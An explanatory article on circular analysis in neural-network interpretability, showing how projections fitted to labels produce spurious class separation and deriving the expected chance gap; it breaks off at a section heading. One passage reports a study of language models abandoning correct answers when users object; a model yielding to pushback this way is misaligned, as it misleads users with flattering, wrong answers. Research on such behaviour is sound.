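# When a projection fitted to labels is shown as evidence that a neural network has learned a concept

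## What is a labelled projection, and what is it taken to show?

A labelled projection is a scatter plot of a neural network's internal activity in which a researcher has used class labels both to choose the axes and to colour the points. Such plots are common in interpretability, the part of AI research that studies what goes on inside networks. When the colours form separate clusters, researchers often take the gap as a sign that the network has learned the concept behind the labels. That inference is unsafe, because a procedure that searches for a gap between two groups of points will often find one even when the groups differ only by chance.

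### Activations, directions and scores

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. An input such as a sentence or a photograph enters as a list of numbers, each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer gives the output. The result depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps over many examples. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. In a language model, each layer computes an activation for every word or word fragment, and researchers commonly keep the one at the end of the text. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

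One can treat a list of *d* numbers as a point in *d*-dimensional space and ask whether a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Early word models gave some reason to expect this, because the step from the point for "king" to the point for "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Researchers now call the idea that concepts correspond to directions the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also list exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, so it is reasonable to look for a direction but not to assume that every concept has one.

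Nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions, so researchers project. They pick a direction *w*, itself a list of *d* numbers, and compute a score for each activation *x*:

*s* = *w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d *x*_d

Projecting onto one direction places the points along a line, and projecting onto two gives a flat plot. The plot depends on *w* as much as on the activations. The same points can form a single cluster along one direction and two separate clusters along another.

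### Making the figure

The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect inputs of two or more classes, for example true statements and false ones. The class of each input is its label.
2. Run every input through the network and record the activation at one layer.
3. Give the activations and the labels to a fitting method, which returns one or two directions.
4. Project the same activations onto those directions and plot the scores.
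5. Colour each point by its label.

Colouring points by their labels is harmless unless the projection was fitted to the same labels on the same points. In that case, a reader sees that the clouds agree with the colours and takes the agreement for a discovery, although the fitting method optimised for it.

Some methods choose axes without using labels. The standard one is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps as much of the variance in the data as a linear projection can (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, 2025). Jeffrey Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Three other common choices of axis use the labels. In the table, *m*_A and *m*_B are the average activations of classes A and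 B.

| Axis | Uses labels? | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | No | Find the direction along which all the points together vary most |
| Difference of means | Yes | Subtract one class average from the other: *w* = *m*_A − *m*_B |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Yes | Find the direction with the most spread between classes relative to the spread within them; for two classes *w* is proportional to *S*⁻¹(*m*_A − *m*_B), where *S* is the covariance matrix within classes |
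| Weight vector of a probe | Yes | Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from *w* · *x* plus a constant, and keep *w* |

*Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu, 2025) includes both kinds of plot for the same data. The authors slightly disturbed the signals that encode word order in a language model and measured how much each part of the model reacted. They plotted these reactions rather than raw activations, but the same reasoning applies. With PCA, jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) were well separated from normal prompts, true statements were less clearly separated from false ones, and toxic comments were hardly separated from harmless ones. With LDA, the margins became sharp. The authors note that LDA explicitly maximises class separation, and in the next sentence they read the sharp margins as "demonstrating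 that perturbations uncover linearly separable features across tasks".

The finding about jailbreaks may well be right. PCA showed the gap without using the labels, and the paper's classifiers distinguished jailbreaks from normal prompts with at least 92 per cent accuracy. The LDA plot adds little to this evidence, since LDA is designed to produce sharper margins.

A plot made with PCA can still have this problem, because labels can influence it in other ways. For example, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) chooses the layer at which the classes are furthest apart.

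### Measuring the gap

In-sample separation is the gap between classes measured on the points used to fit the projection. Held-out separation is the gap measured on points not used to fit or choose it. The two can differ greatly, and a figure made by the procedure above shows only the in-sample gap.

A common measure of either gap is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. Suppose three true statements score 3, 5 and 6 along some axis, and three false ones score 1, 2 and 4. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means that the classes do not overlap, and guessing would give 0.5.

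To judge whether 0.89 is impressive, we need a null hypothesis, which is a statement that there is no effect, precise enough for us to work out what the data would look like if it were true. For a labelled projection, the natural null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tests a hypothesis of this form by shuffling the labels among the inputs, leaving the activations unchanged, and rerunning the whole probing procedure, including the split into training and test data. Under this null hypothesis, the held-out AUROC should be close to 0.5. The in-sample AUROC can be higher, because the probe is fitted to any chance pattern in the shuffled labels.

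Statisticians and neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping: using the same data to choose an analysis and to report its result, when the result depends on the choice even if there is no effect. In the best-known account, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues worried mainly about brain imaging researchers who select the brain locations that respond to some condition and then use the same recordings to report how strongly those locations respond. Their argument also covers directions in activation space. Selecting locations means giving them a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. Fitting a direction is the same operation, except that each entry of the activation can have any weight, which leaves more room to fit the noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that with 100 points in 100 dimensions, a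 flat boundary always separates the classes perfectly, even if both classes come from the same distribution.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe the mechanism as one in which noise inflates the result of the analysis. For example, any two finite groups of points have slightly different averages, if only by chance. The difference-of-means direction runs from one average to the other, so a plot along it shows the full distance between them, even when that distance is due to chance.

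### Four claims from one picture

Authors seldom say precisely what a separated figure is evidence for. *Activations as Features* offers a mild example. *Activations as Features* (2025) shows essays with high and low marks in different regions of a plot, and reads this as "strong discriminative power" in the activations. Here the projection method, t-SNE, ignores labels and tries to keep near neighbours together, so the axes are not at fault. Still, the phrase suggests that the activations would also sort essays outside the plot. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) goes further and treats separation in activation space as revealing how well a network represents one concept relative to others. At least four claims are in play:

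1. These points separate along this axis.
2. New points of the same kind would separate along it.
3. Training produced the separation.
4. The network uses the separation in computing its output.

If the plot is drawn correctly, the claim about these 200 sentences is true, but it is of little interest because researchers want to know about other sentences. Circularity invalidates the inference from the plotted sentences to others. If the fitted axis would have separated the plotted points under almost any labelling, their separation is almost no evidence about new points. To support a claim about new points, a researcher has to measure separation on held-out data or correct in some other way for having fitted the axis.

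Even if the separation holds on new points, training may not be the cause. A network with random weights also turns different inputs into different activations. If toxic comments contain swear words and harmless comments do not, the two classes may well be separated in an untrained network, and new comments will be separated too. Showing that training matters therefore requires a comparison between networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing interpretability results against the null hypothesis that they arise from random computation. One way to do this is to apply the same method to copies of the network with randomised weights and see whether the result is similar.

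Showing that a network uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. The rest of the network may ignore that information, and the only way to find out is to alter the activations and watch the output. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, separated this claim from the claim about new points. They studied how eight language models respond when a user objects to a correct answer. In each model, they looked for a difference-of-means direction between episodes in which the model switched to a wrong answer and episodes in which it kept the correct one. They fitted the direction repeatedly, each time leaving out one question and scoring that question's episodes, so the reported AUROC is held-out. Before collecting any data, they set a minimum AUROC of 0.70, and they also required each direction to beat a comparison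 with shuffled labels. Three models passed: Qwen2.5-7B with 0.778, Qwen2.5-14B with 0.720 and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.710.

They then removed the direction from the activations at every layer and counted wrong answers again. Qwen2.5-7B gave in 4.8 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), while Llama-3.1-8B gave in 1.4 points more often (interval −2.0 to 4.8). The Llama direction predicted capitulation on questions not used in the fit, but removing it had no detectable effect. The interval doesn't rule out a small effect, so Llama may still make some use of the direction. Both models' directions passed the held-out test, so held-out scores alone would not have shown that removal had a detectable effect only in Qwen.

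Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truthfulness. The internal features that align best with the probe's weight vector need not drive the model's answers, and the researchers argue that inspecting the weight vector alone cannot show which features do.

### Where fitting on labels is legitimate

Fitting on labels is still a reasonable way to build a detector. Anyone who wants to detect false statements or jailbreaks needs labelled examples with and without the property, and will naturally look for the direction that best separates them. The detector is then judged by its performance on new examples, not by a picture of the training points.

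Illustration is also a legitimate use, though researchers disagree about its value. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues each answered the same questions about circularity in brain imaging. Thomas Nichols considered plots of selected data crucial for experts. Edward Vul thought them no more helpful than a drawing made by hand, and more misleading because they look like evidence. They agreed that circular plots help with exploration and with telling a paper's story, but mislead when presented as evidence unaffected by selection, and that such plots should carry a disclaimer. By that standard, the LDA plot of Melo and colleagues is acceptable as a picture of what a fitted classifier does to their data, but the word "demonstrating" overstates what it shows.

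## Why does a fitted projection separate points that do not differ?

Suppose a researcher runs 100 sentences through a language model whose activations have 4,096 numbers each, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, and then assigns the labels A and B at random, fifty of each, so that the labels have nothing to do with the activations. Suppose also, to keep the algebra simple, that the activations are independent draws from a single isotropic Gaussian, meaning one with the same variance in every direction. A plot along the difference of means will still show two clouds almost thirteen standard deviations apart, and some versions of LDA will collapse each cloud to a single point.

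### How many labellings can a plane separate?

A direction separates two classes perfectly if every A scores above some threshold and every B below it. Geometrically, a flat boundary at right angles to the direction then lies between the classes: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. There are 2^*N* ways to give *N* points one of two labels. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), Thomas Cover used a theorem from classical geometry to work out how many of them such a boundary can separate. For boundaries through the origin, the number is

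*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)]

The points need only be in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points stays separable for at least one label of the new point. It stays separable for both labels if some separating plane passes through the new point, because tilting that plane slightly can put the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so *C*(*N*, *d*−1) labellings stay separable for both labels. Hence *C*(*N*+1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d*−1), and applying this relation repeatedly gives the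 formula.

Dividing by 2^*N* gives the share of labellings that a plane can separate. This share equals the probability that *N*−1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than *d* heads. If *N* is at most *d*, there are too few tosses to produce *d* heads, so the share is 100 per cent. If *N* = 2*d*, there are 2*d*−1 tosses and the share is exactly half, by symmetry. For this reason, Cover's earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight. The share rises fairly abruptly as dimensions are added. With 100 points, it is about 2 per cent in 40 dimensions, half in 50 and about 98 per cent in 60.

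The example has 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, so a plane can separate the points under all 2^100 (roughly 10^30) possible labellings. The researcher could label the sentences by truth, by coin toss or by whether they contain an even number of letters, and a perfect boundary would exist each time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose 100 points in 100 dimensions, which is right at the limit of where such a boundary is guaranteed.

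Most probes also fit a constant, so their boundary does not have to pass through the origin. This is equivalent to adding one dimension, so *d* becomes *d*+1 in the formula. For example, four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

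The number of separable labellings does not depend on the variance of the points. Squashing the cloud almost flat in most directions leaves the number unchanged, provided the points remain in general position. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) credits Jakob Steiner with proving the underlying geometric result in two and three dimensions in 1826, and Ludwig Schläfli with later extending it to any number of dimensions.

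Cover's theorem guarantees that a separating direction exists, but a particular fitting method might not find it, and the theorem does not give the width of the gap. For the difference of means, a short calculation shows whether the direction separates the two groups and how wide the gap is.

### The width of the gap

If a single coordinate of the activations has standard deviation σ, the average of fifty draws has standard deviation σ/√50, and the difference between two such averages has standard deviation σ√(2/50), or 0.2σ. A gap of that size would be too small to see in a plot.

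But all 4,096 coordinates have a chance difference of about 0.2σ, some positive and some negative. The difference-of-means direction weights each coordinate by its own chance difference, so every coordinate moves the A's up and the B's down on average. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the class averages is about 0.2σ × √4,096 = 0.2σ × 64 = 12.8σ, which is also the gap in the plot.

The points do not spread out to match. For Gaussian data, the deviations of points from their class average are independent of the averages themselves. As far as those deviations are concerned, the fitted axis is an arbitrary direction, and the standard deviation within each class along it is still about σ. With *n* points per class,

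gap ≈ √(2*d*/*n*) within-class standard deviations.

The in-sample AUROC is the probability that a random A scores higher than a random B. A's score minus B's has a mean equal to the gap and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units, so the AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), or Φ(√(*d*/*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the example, the AUROC is 1 to more than ten decimal places, although new points would show no gap on average.

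Adding data shrinks the gap only in inverse proportion to the square root of *n*. With 5,000 sentences per class instead of 50, random labels would still yield a gap of 1.28 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.82.

The fitted plot would look almost the same if the concept were really there. For isotropic data, a real difference between the class means and the chance difference add as squares. Suppose the true class means lie two standard deviations apart, a substantial difference that would give an AUROC of 0.92 along the true axis. The gap in the fitted plot would grow only from 12.8 to √(2² + 12.8²), or just under 13. A reader would struggle to see that change, so the plot is nearly useless as evidence for or against the concept.

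### Correlated activations

Real activations are far from isotropic. Their coordinates are correlated, and a few directions account for much of the variance. To account for this in the derivation, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal axes of the cloud, which are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix.

1. The squared distance between the two class averages is now about (2/*n*) × Σλ, since each axis contributes in proportion to its variance.
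2. The chance difference tends to be largest along the axes with the most variance, so the fitted direction leans towards them. The variance within classes along that direction is therefore an average of the λ's in which each λ has a weight proportional to itself, which comes to Σλ²/Σλ.
3. Dividing the squared distance by this variance gives a squared gap of (2/*n*) × (Σλ)²/Σλ².

The last factor is the effective dimension, or participation ratio, which we can call *D*. It has the value *d* if all directions have equal variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. The general formula is the isotropic one with *D* in place of *d*:

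gap ≈ √(2*D*/*n*), and in-sample AUROC ≈ Φ(√(*D*/*n*)).

With random labels, an effective dimension of 50, and fifty points per class, the gap is √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.84. Many readers would call that a respectable result for a concept direction.

The formula is approximate. If one direction dominates the variance, the gap depends heavily on how the labels happen to fall along that direction, so it varies a good deal from one random labelling to another.

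### What is the effective dimension of a language model's activations?

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several copies of a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, activations of width 768) and computed the participation ratio at each layer. The ratio dropped to roughly ten in the middle of the network and rose to seventy or more at the last layer. The expected artefact can therefore differ considerably between layers of the same network.

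Larger models do not necessarily have higher effective dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured ten instruction-tuned models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda removed from each activation the direction of the word fragment that the model was about to predict, then split the rest into three parts according to variance. These were a leading part containing the directions along which prompts differ most, an intermediate part, and a large remainder. On 14 short questions, each worded 16 ways, the leading part had an effective dimension between 2.3 and 5.0, and the remainder between 33 and 65. On 96 story openings, the effective dimension of the leading part was higher, between 5.9 and 23.4.

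Width made no discernible difference. Llama 8B had a leading part of 4.0 on the questions and 9.3 on the stories. Llama 70B, which is twice as wide, had 4.0 and 10.7. The variety of the inputs mattered much more, so a researcher has to measure the effective dimension on the inputs in the figure rather than look it up for the model.

These values probably underestimate the effective dimension of the whole activation somewhat, because the leading part leaves out variance that lies elsewhere and the samples are small. *N* points span at most *N*−1 dimensions, so no estimate from 96 inputs can exceed 95. For Gaussian data with effective dimension *D*, the estimate from *N* inputs is about 1/(1/*D* + 1/*N*), so 96 inputs would give about 49 if the true value were 100. A reasonable guess for varied text is between ten and a hundred, with lower values when the inputs are very similar.

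*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports a much higher figure, roughly 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers of a model with two billion parameters. This figure cannot go into the formula above because it is for a different part of the network, the feed-forward blocks, and measures a different quantity. The calculation uses the energy of each coordinate rather than the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so two coordinates that always move together count as two.

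The next table applies the formula for the difference of means to random labels.

| Effective dimension | Comparable case | Gap, 50 per class | AUROC, 50 per class | AUROC, 500 per class | AUROC, 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Llama 8B, leading part, reworded questions (Guda) | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 10 | Middle layers of a small model (Oskin) | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
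| 50 | Between the two cases from Oskin | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 70 | Last layer of a small model (Oskin) | 1.7 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 4,096 | Isotropic noise at the width of Llama 8B | 12.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The running example therefore exaggerates what a difference-of-means plot of raw language-model activations would show. With fifty examples per class, random labels should produce overlapping clouds with a visible shift between them. A gap of ten standard deviations in such a plot is unlikely to be due to chance, unless the researcher has processed the activations in a way that raises their effective dimension.

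A common step, rescaling every coordinate to unit variance, can greatly increase the effective dimension *D*. Researchers may do this because language models often develop outlier dimensions, single coordinates with enormous values, which would otherwise dominate. For example, 4,095 independent coordinates with variance 1 and one with variance 4,095 have an effective dimension of about 4. Rescaling raises it to 4,096, and the typical gap that random labels produce with fifty points per class rises from 0.4 to 12.8. *D* therefore has to be calculated from the activations as they enter the fit, after any rescaling.

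### LDA and data piling

A low effective dimension offers no protection when the axis comes from LDA. The factor *S*⁻¹ in the LDA formula stretches directions of low variance and shrinks directions of high variance until all have the same variance within classes, which undoes the correlations that kept the artefact small. What counts is then the plain number of dimensions. For Gaussian data with random labels, *N* = 2*n* points in total and *d* below *N*−3, the expected squared gap along the LDA direction is

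(2*d*/*n*) × (*N*−2)/(*N*−*d*−3).

With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples per class, the gap is about 1.7 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.88, however strongly the coordinates are correlated. If the same data have an effective dimension of 10, a difference-of-means plot would show a gap of only 0.06 standard deviations.

As *d* approaches *N*, the denominator goes to zero and the gap grows without limit. When *d* exceeds *N*, all the points in each class can project to a single value. In the running example, a direction along which every A scores exactly 1 and every B exactly 0 must satisfy 100 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights. For points in general position, this system has infinitely many solutions.

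Statisticians call this data piling. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied the piling direction that puts the two dots furthest apart. Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) note in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification* that piling is possible for any data with more than *N*−2 dimensions. They regard it as a sign of overfitting, since new points do not land on the same two dots. In the running example, the dots would be about 12.6σ apart, and turning the axis only 9 degrees from the difference of means would remove all the scatter within each class.

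Two LDA plots of the same activations can look quite different, because whether the points pile depends on how the software handles *S*. With 100 points in two classes, *S* has rank at most 98, so it has no inverse in 4,096 dimensions and the program must use a substitute. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of *S*. Chang and colleagues explain that the resulting axis tends to the maximal data piling direction as the constant shrinks towards zero. If the program instead uses a generalised inverse of *S*, it discards the directions in which the points have no scatter within classes, and the points need not pile.

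You cannot tell from the dots alone whether the classes differ. In Ahn's dissertation, *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis* (2006), two data sets each collapse to two dots along the maximal data piling direction. The first is a simulation with 60 points in 4,000 dimensions. Its two classes have a large real difference, with means of 0.1 and −0.1 in every coordinate, and even the first principal component, which uses no labels, separates them well. The second contains measurements of 5,705 genes in 105 breast cancer patients, of whom 71 survived and 34 died. A classifier based on the maximal data piling direction was wrong half the time in cross-validation, which fits the direction on some patients and tests it on the rest. Always predicting survival would have been wrong only about a third of the time.

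Piling can also affect probes. The support vector machine is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points of both classes. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) proves that it has close mathematical connections with both the difference of means and the maximal data piling direction. In another of Ahn's simulations, with 40 points in 50 dimensions, about ten points of each class had identical scores along the support vector axis. If many points line up at the inner edge of each cloud, the classifier may have had nearly enough dimensions to give each point any score.

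### More than two classes

Random labels can also produce an orderly arrangement of several classes. Suppose the researcher randomly assigns the activations to three groups of fifty instead of two. The calculation above applies to every pair of group averages, or centroids, so all three distances are about 12.8σ and the centroids form an almost perfect equilateral triangle. Four groups would give a regular tetrahedron, and *K* groups a regular simplex, in which every corner is equally far from every other.

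Ahn shows more generally that any two independent draws from one distribution lie about √(2Σλ) apart if Σλ²/(Σλ)², which equals 1/*D*, is close to zero. Earlier results required nearly independent coordinates, which would exclude most activations. Ahn's condition allows correlation as long as the effective dimension is high. Centroids of random groups are also draws from one distribution, with all variances divided by *n*, so the result applies to them too, and larger groups make the simplex smaller without changing its shape.

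Three centroids lie on a plane, so a plot on that plane shows their full triangle, with each group in its own corner. Readers can easily take this as evidence that the network keeps three concepts equally distinct. Four centroids need three dimensions, so a flat plot shows their tetrahedron from one side, but even that view looks more regular than most people expect of noise.

How regular the triangle looks also depends on the effective dimension. The distances between centroids vary by a fraction of about 1/√(2*D*), which is 1 per cent in the running example, 10 per cent for an effective dimension of 50, and 22 per cent for an effective dimension of 10. At the values that Oskin found in middle layers, chance would produce a rather lopsided triangle. Noise produces a nearly perfect triangle when the activations have a high effective dimension, for instance after rescaling.

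### When is it harmless to reuse the data?

The quantity to check for a difference-of-means plot is 2*D*/*n*, the squared gap expected from random labels. With 50 examples per class for every effective dimension, the chance gap is 0.2 standard deviations and the chance AUROC is about 0.56, a separation that is negligible for most purposes. This ratio requires 500 examples per class if the effective dimension is 10 and 5,000 if it is 100.

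Fewer examples will do if the observed gap is large. The squares of the real and chance differences roughly add, so the corrected gap is the square root of the observed gap squared minus 2*D*/*n*. With fifty examples per class, an observed gap of 3 standard deviations and an effective dimension of 10, the corrected gap is √(9 − 0.4), or 2.9, so reusing the data has barely inflated the gap. If the effective dimension is 100, the corrected gap is √(9 − 4), or 2.2, so the plot exaggerates the difference by about a third. At that dimension, an observed gap of 2.1 would be almost entirely due to chance.

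For LDA, and for probes with little or no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the full number of dimensions replaces *D*. Fifty examples per class for each of 4,096 dimensions comes to about 205,000 per class, far more than most labelled data sets contain. A researcher who first reduces the activations to twenty principal components, without using the labels, needs only about 1,000 per class. Regularised probes fall somewhere in between, because the penalty limits how much they rely on directions with little variance.

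The pattern-recognition site 37steps describes how Cover's curve led researchers to limit the number of features to half the number of samples before training a classifier. This older rule of thumb is much too lenient to prevent spurious separation. At that limit, LDA fitted to random labels still produces a gap of about two standard deviations and an in-sample AUROC of 0.92.

All of these thresholds assume that the researcher fits one axis, once, at a layer chosen without looking at the gap.

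## Which ways of drawing the figure let the labels in?

Researchers often choose among several projection methods, and before projecting they also choose a layer, a set of neurons and a set of examples. Labels can influence each of these choices, so they may account for part of the separation even in a figure with unsupervised axes. Biologists have studied the projection methods closely because they often plot hundreds or thousands of measurements on a few dozen specimens. Several have run the methods on data with no class difference.

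### Partial least squares

Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), a common choice in chemistry and genomics, finds the axis along which the scores have the greatest covariance with the labels. It then subtracts what that axis accounts for and finds a second axis the same way. With two classes, the first axis is the difference of means, because a feature's covariance with the label is proportional to the difference between its two class averages.

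Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, drew points from a uniform distribution, labelled them at random, and reduced the ratio of samples to features from 2:1 to 1:2, 1:20 and 1:200. The two classes became easier to separate in the plots as the ratio fell, and PLS-DA separated them perfectly when there were at least twice as many features as samples. In cross-validation, the first axis misclassified 53, 53, 50 and 48 per cent of the points, which is no better than guessing.

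The first axis is the difference of means, so the formula √(2*d*/*n*) predicts the gap between the classes along it. For the four ratios, the predicted gaps are about 1.4, 2.8, 8.9 and 28 within-class standard deviations. A two-dimensional PLS-DA plot separates the classes somewhat more, because the second axis also comes from the labels. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues say that data sets with 50 samples and 50,000 genes are common. Independent features and random labels would produce a gap of about 63 standard deviations at that ratio.

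PLS-DA can still be a good way to find relevant features. When the same researchers made the two classes form real clusters, it identified the ten features responsible for the clusters better than PCA did, particularly with few samples.

### Between-group PCA

Biologists who study shape record the coordinates of many landmarks on each bone or face, so they too have more variables than specimens. LDA breaks down in this case, and some of them turned to between-group PCA instead. It runs PCA on the group averages and then projects every specimen onto the resulting axes. The averages depend on the labels, so the method is supervised, even though its name suggests otherwise. With two groups, the only axis is the line through the two averages, which is again the difference of means. Averaging a network's activations for each of several concepts, running PCA on the averages and projecting the individual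 inputs onto the axes also produces a between-group PCA plot.

Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between‑Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, simulated 30 specimens with 300 independent Gaussian variables and divided them arbitrarily into three groups of ten. Between-group PCA and partial least squares gave the same plot, with three clearly separate groups at the corners of the nearly equilateral triangle that random centroids form. Twelve repetitions gave the same triangle in different orientations. Bookstein puts the separation at about four within-group standard deviations, which fits the distance from each group's average to the centre of the plot (about 4.5) rather than the distance between two group averages (about 7.7).

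Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain the artefact in terms of what the projection discards. Differences among *g* averages span only *g*−1 dimensions, so the plot keeps all of them. For independent variables, it keeps only a fraction (*g*−1)/*p* of the variation within groups, where *p* is the number of variables. With *n* specimens per group, the groups' share of the variance in the plot is therefore

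*p* / (*p* + *g*(*n*−1)),

even if the groups do not differ. Their first simulation had three groups of 40 specimens and 12, 120 or 360 variables. For those sizes, the formula gives shares of 9, 51 and 75 per cent.

They repeated the exercise with random data that had the same correlations as real bones. The false separation shrank because the correlations lowered the effective dimension of the data. It shrank more for marmot jaws, where ten principal components account for 90 per cent of the variance, than for vervet monkey skulls, where 56 are needed. In another set of simulations, they made the variance of the *i*-th principal component proportional to 1/*i*, a decline they consider typical of shape data, or even too gradual. Eighty such variables have an effective dimension of about 15. With 20 specimens per group, the gap expected by chance is about 1.2 standard deviations, compared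 with 2.8 for eighty independent variables.

Researchers disagree about how much this false separation matters in practice. Bookstein calls the method "always untrustworthy, never authoritative". Mitteroecker and Schaefer (2022), in *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, consider the effect rather small for realistic shape data with real group differences. Differences in effective dimension explain much of the disagreement. Bookstein's most striking examples use independent variables, while shape measurements are highly correlated, and real differences between species can be large. Applying either conclusion to activations requires measuring their effective dimension.

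Having at least as many cases per group as variables, a popular rule of thumb, would not remove the false differences between groups either. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models* (Farnell, 2022) suggests this rule for a more general method whose two-level version is equivalent to between-group PCA. In its simulations with 300 independent variables and three identical groups, the false differences became quite small once each group had 300 members. For a plain between-group projection, however, the expected gap at that size is still √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small to produce separate clouds but large enough to produce a visible shift.

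### Small classes

Unequal groups cause a second problem, which matters for rare concepts. The average of a small group is less precise, so it tends to land further from the others. With *n*_A and *n*_B examples, the squared chance gap along the difference of means is

*D* × (1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B),

where *D* is again the effective dimension. The smaller class largely determines the result. For example, ten jailbreaks compared with 10,000 ordinary prompts give almost the same artefact as 20 examples of each.

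Farnell tested this by keeping one group at ten members while the other two grew to 300, and the small group remained an outlier throughout. By the formula, the two large groups should be 1.4 standard deviations apart, and the small one 5.6 from either. Giving larger groups more weight in the covariance matrices corrected the variance estimates but left the false separation in the plot. A reader who sees a rare class at the far end of an axis should therefore check how many members it has before concluding that the network represents it as unusually distinct.

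### One group of women, split in two

Mitteroecker and Schaefer compared three projections on face scans of 100 female and 100 male adolescents, with 250 landmarks per face. They split the females arbitrarily into the first 50 and the remaining 50. A sound plot should show some difference between the sexes and none between the two groups of females.

In an ordinary PCA plot, the two female groups overlapped completely. A cross-validated classifier that used the two plotted components assigned females to the correct group 50 per cent of the time, as expected, and identified sex correctly 64 per cent of the time. Between-group PCA raised the accuracy for sex to 74 per cent but also moved the two female groups slightly apart. When the researchers reduced the data to four ordinary principal components before using between-group PCA, the two female groups were closer together and the accuracy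 for sex was 75 per cent.

The third method, canonical variate analysis, is LDA for any number of groups. When the data were first reduced to four principal components, its results were similar to those of between-group PCA. With 100 components, it separated the sexes completely, but it also showed a strong difference between the two halves of the female sample. For Gaussian data, the distance expected between those halves by chance is 0.4 standard deviations with four components and 2.9 with 100.

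This comparison also shows a drawback of avoiding labels. PCA showed no false difference between the halves, but it understated the real difference between the sexes. With more than two components, the classifier identified sex over 80 per cent of the time. Overlap in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that a network does not distinguish two classes. Mitteroecker and Schaefer recommend applying a supervised projection to the first few principal components (5 to 15, in their experience) and supporting any claim of separation with cross-validated classification. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, propose cross-validating the plot itself by placing each specimen on axes fitted without it.

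The next table compares the experiments on one scale. For each design, the gap is the distance the chance formulas predict between two group averages, measured in within-group standard deviations.

| Data with no group difference | Projection | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz-Perez and colleagues: two samples per feature | PLS-DA, first axis | 1.4 |
| Same, 200 features per sample | PLS-DA, first axis | 28 |
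| Cardini and colleagues: groups of 40, 12 independent variables | Between-group PCA | 0.8 |
| Same, 360 independent variables | Between-group PCA | 4.2 |
| Bookstein: groups of 10, 300 independent variables | Between-group PCA | 7.7 |
| Farnell: groups of 300, 300 independent variables | Between-group PCA | 1.4 |
| Mitteroecker and Schaefer: two groups of 50 females | PCA, two components | 0.3 |
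| Same, after reduction to 4 components | Canonical variate analysis | 0.4 |
| Same, after reduction to 100 components | Canonical variate analysis | 2.9 |

### When the classes differ but the axis is still wrong

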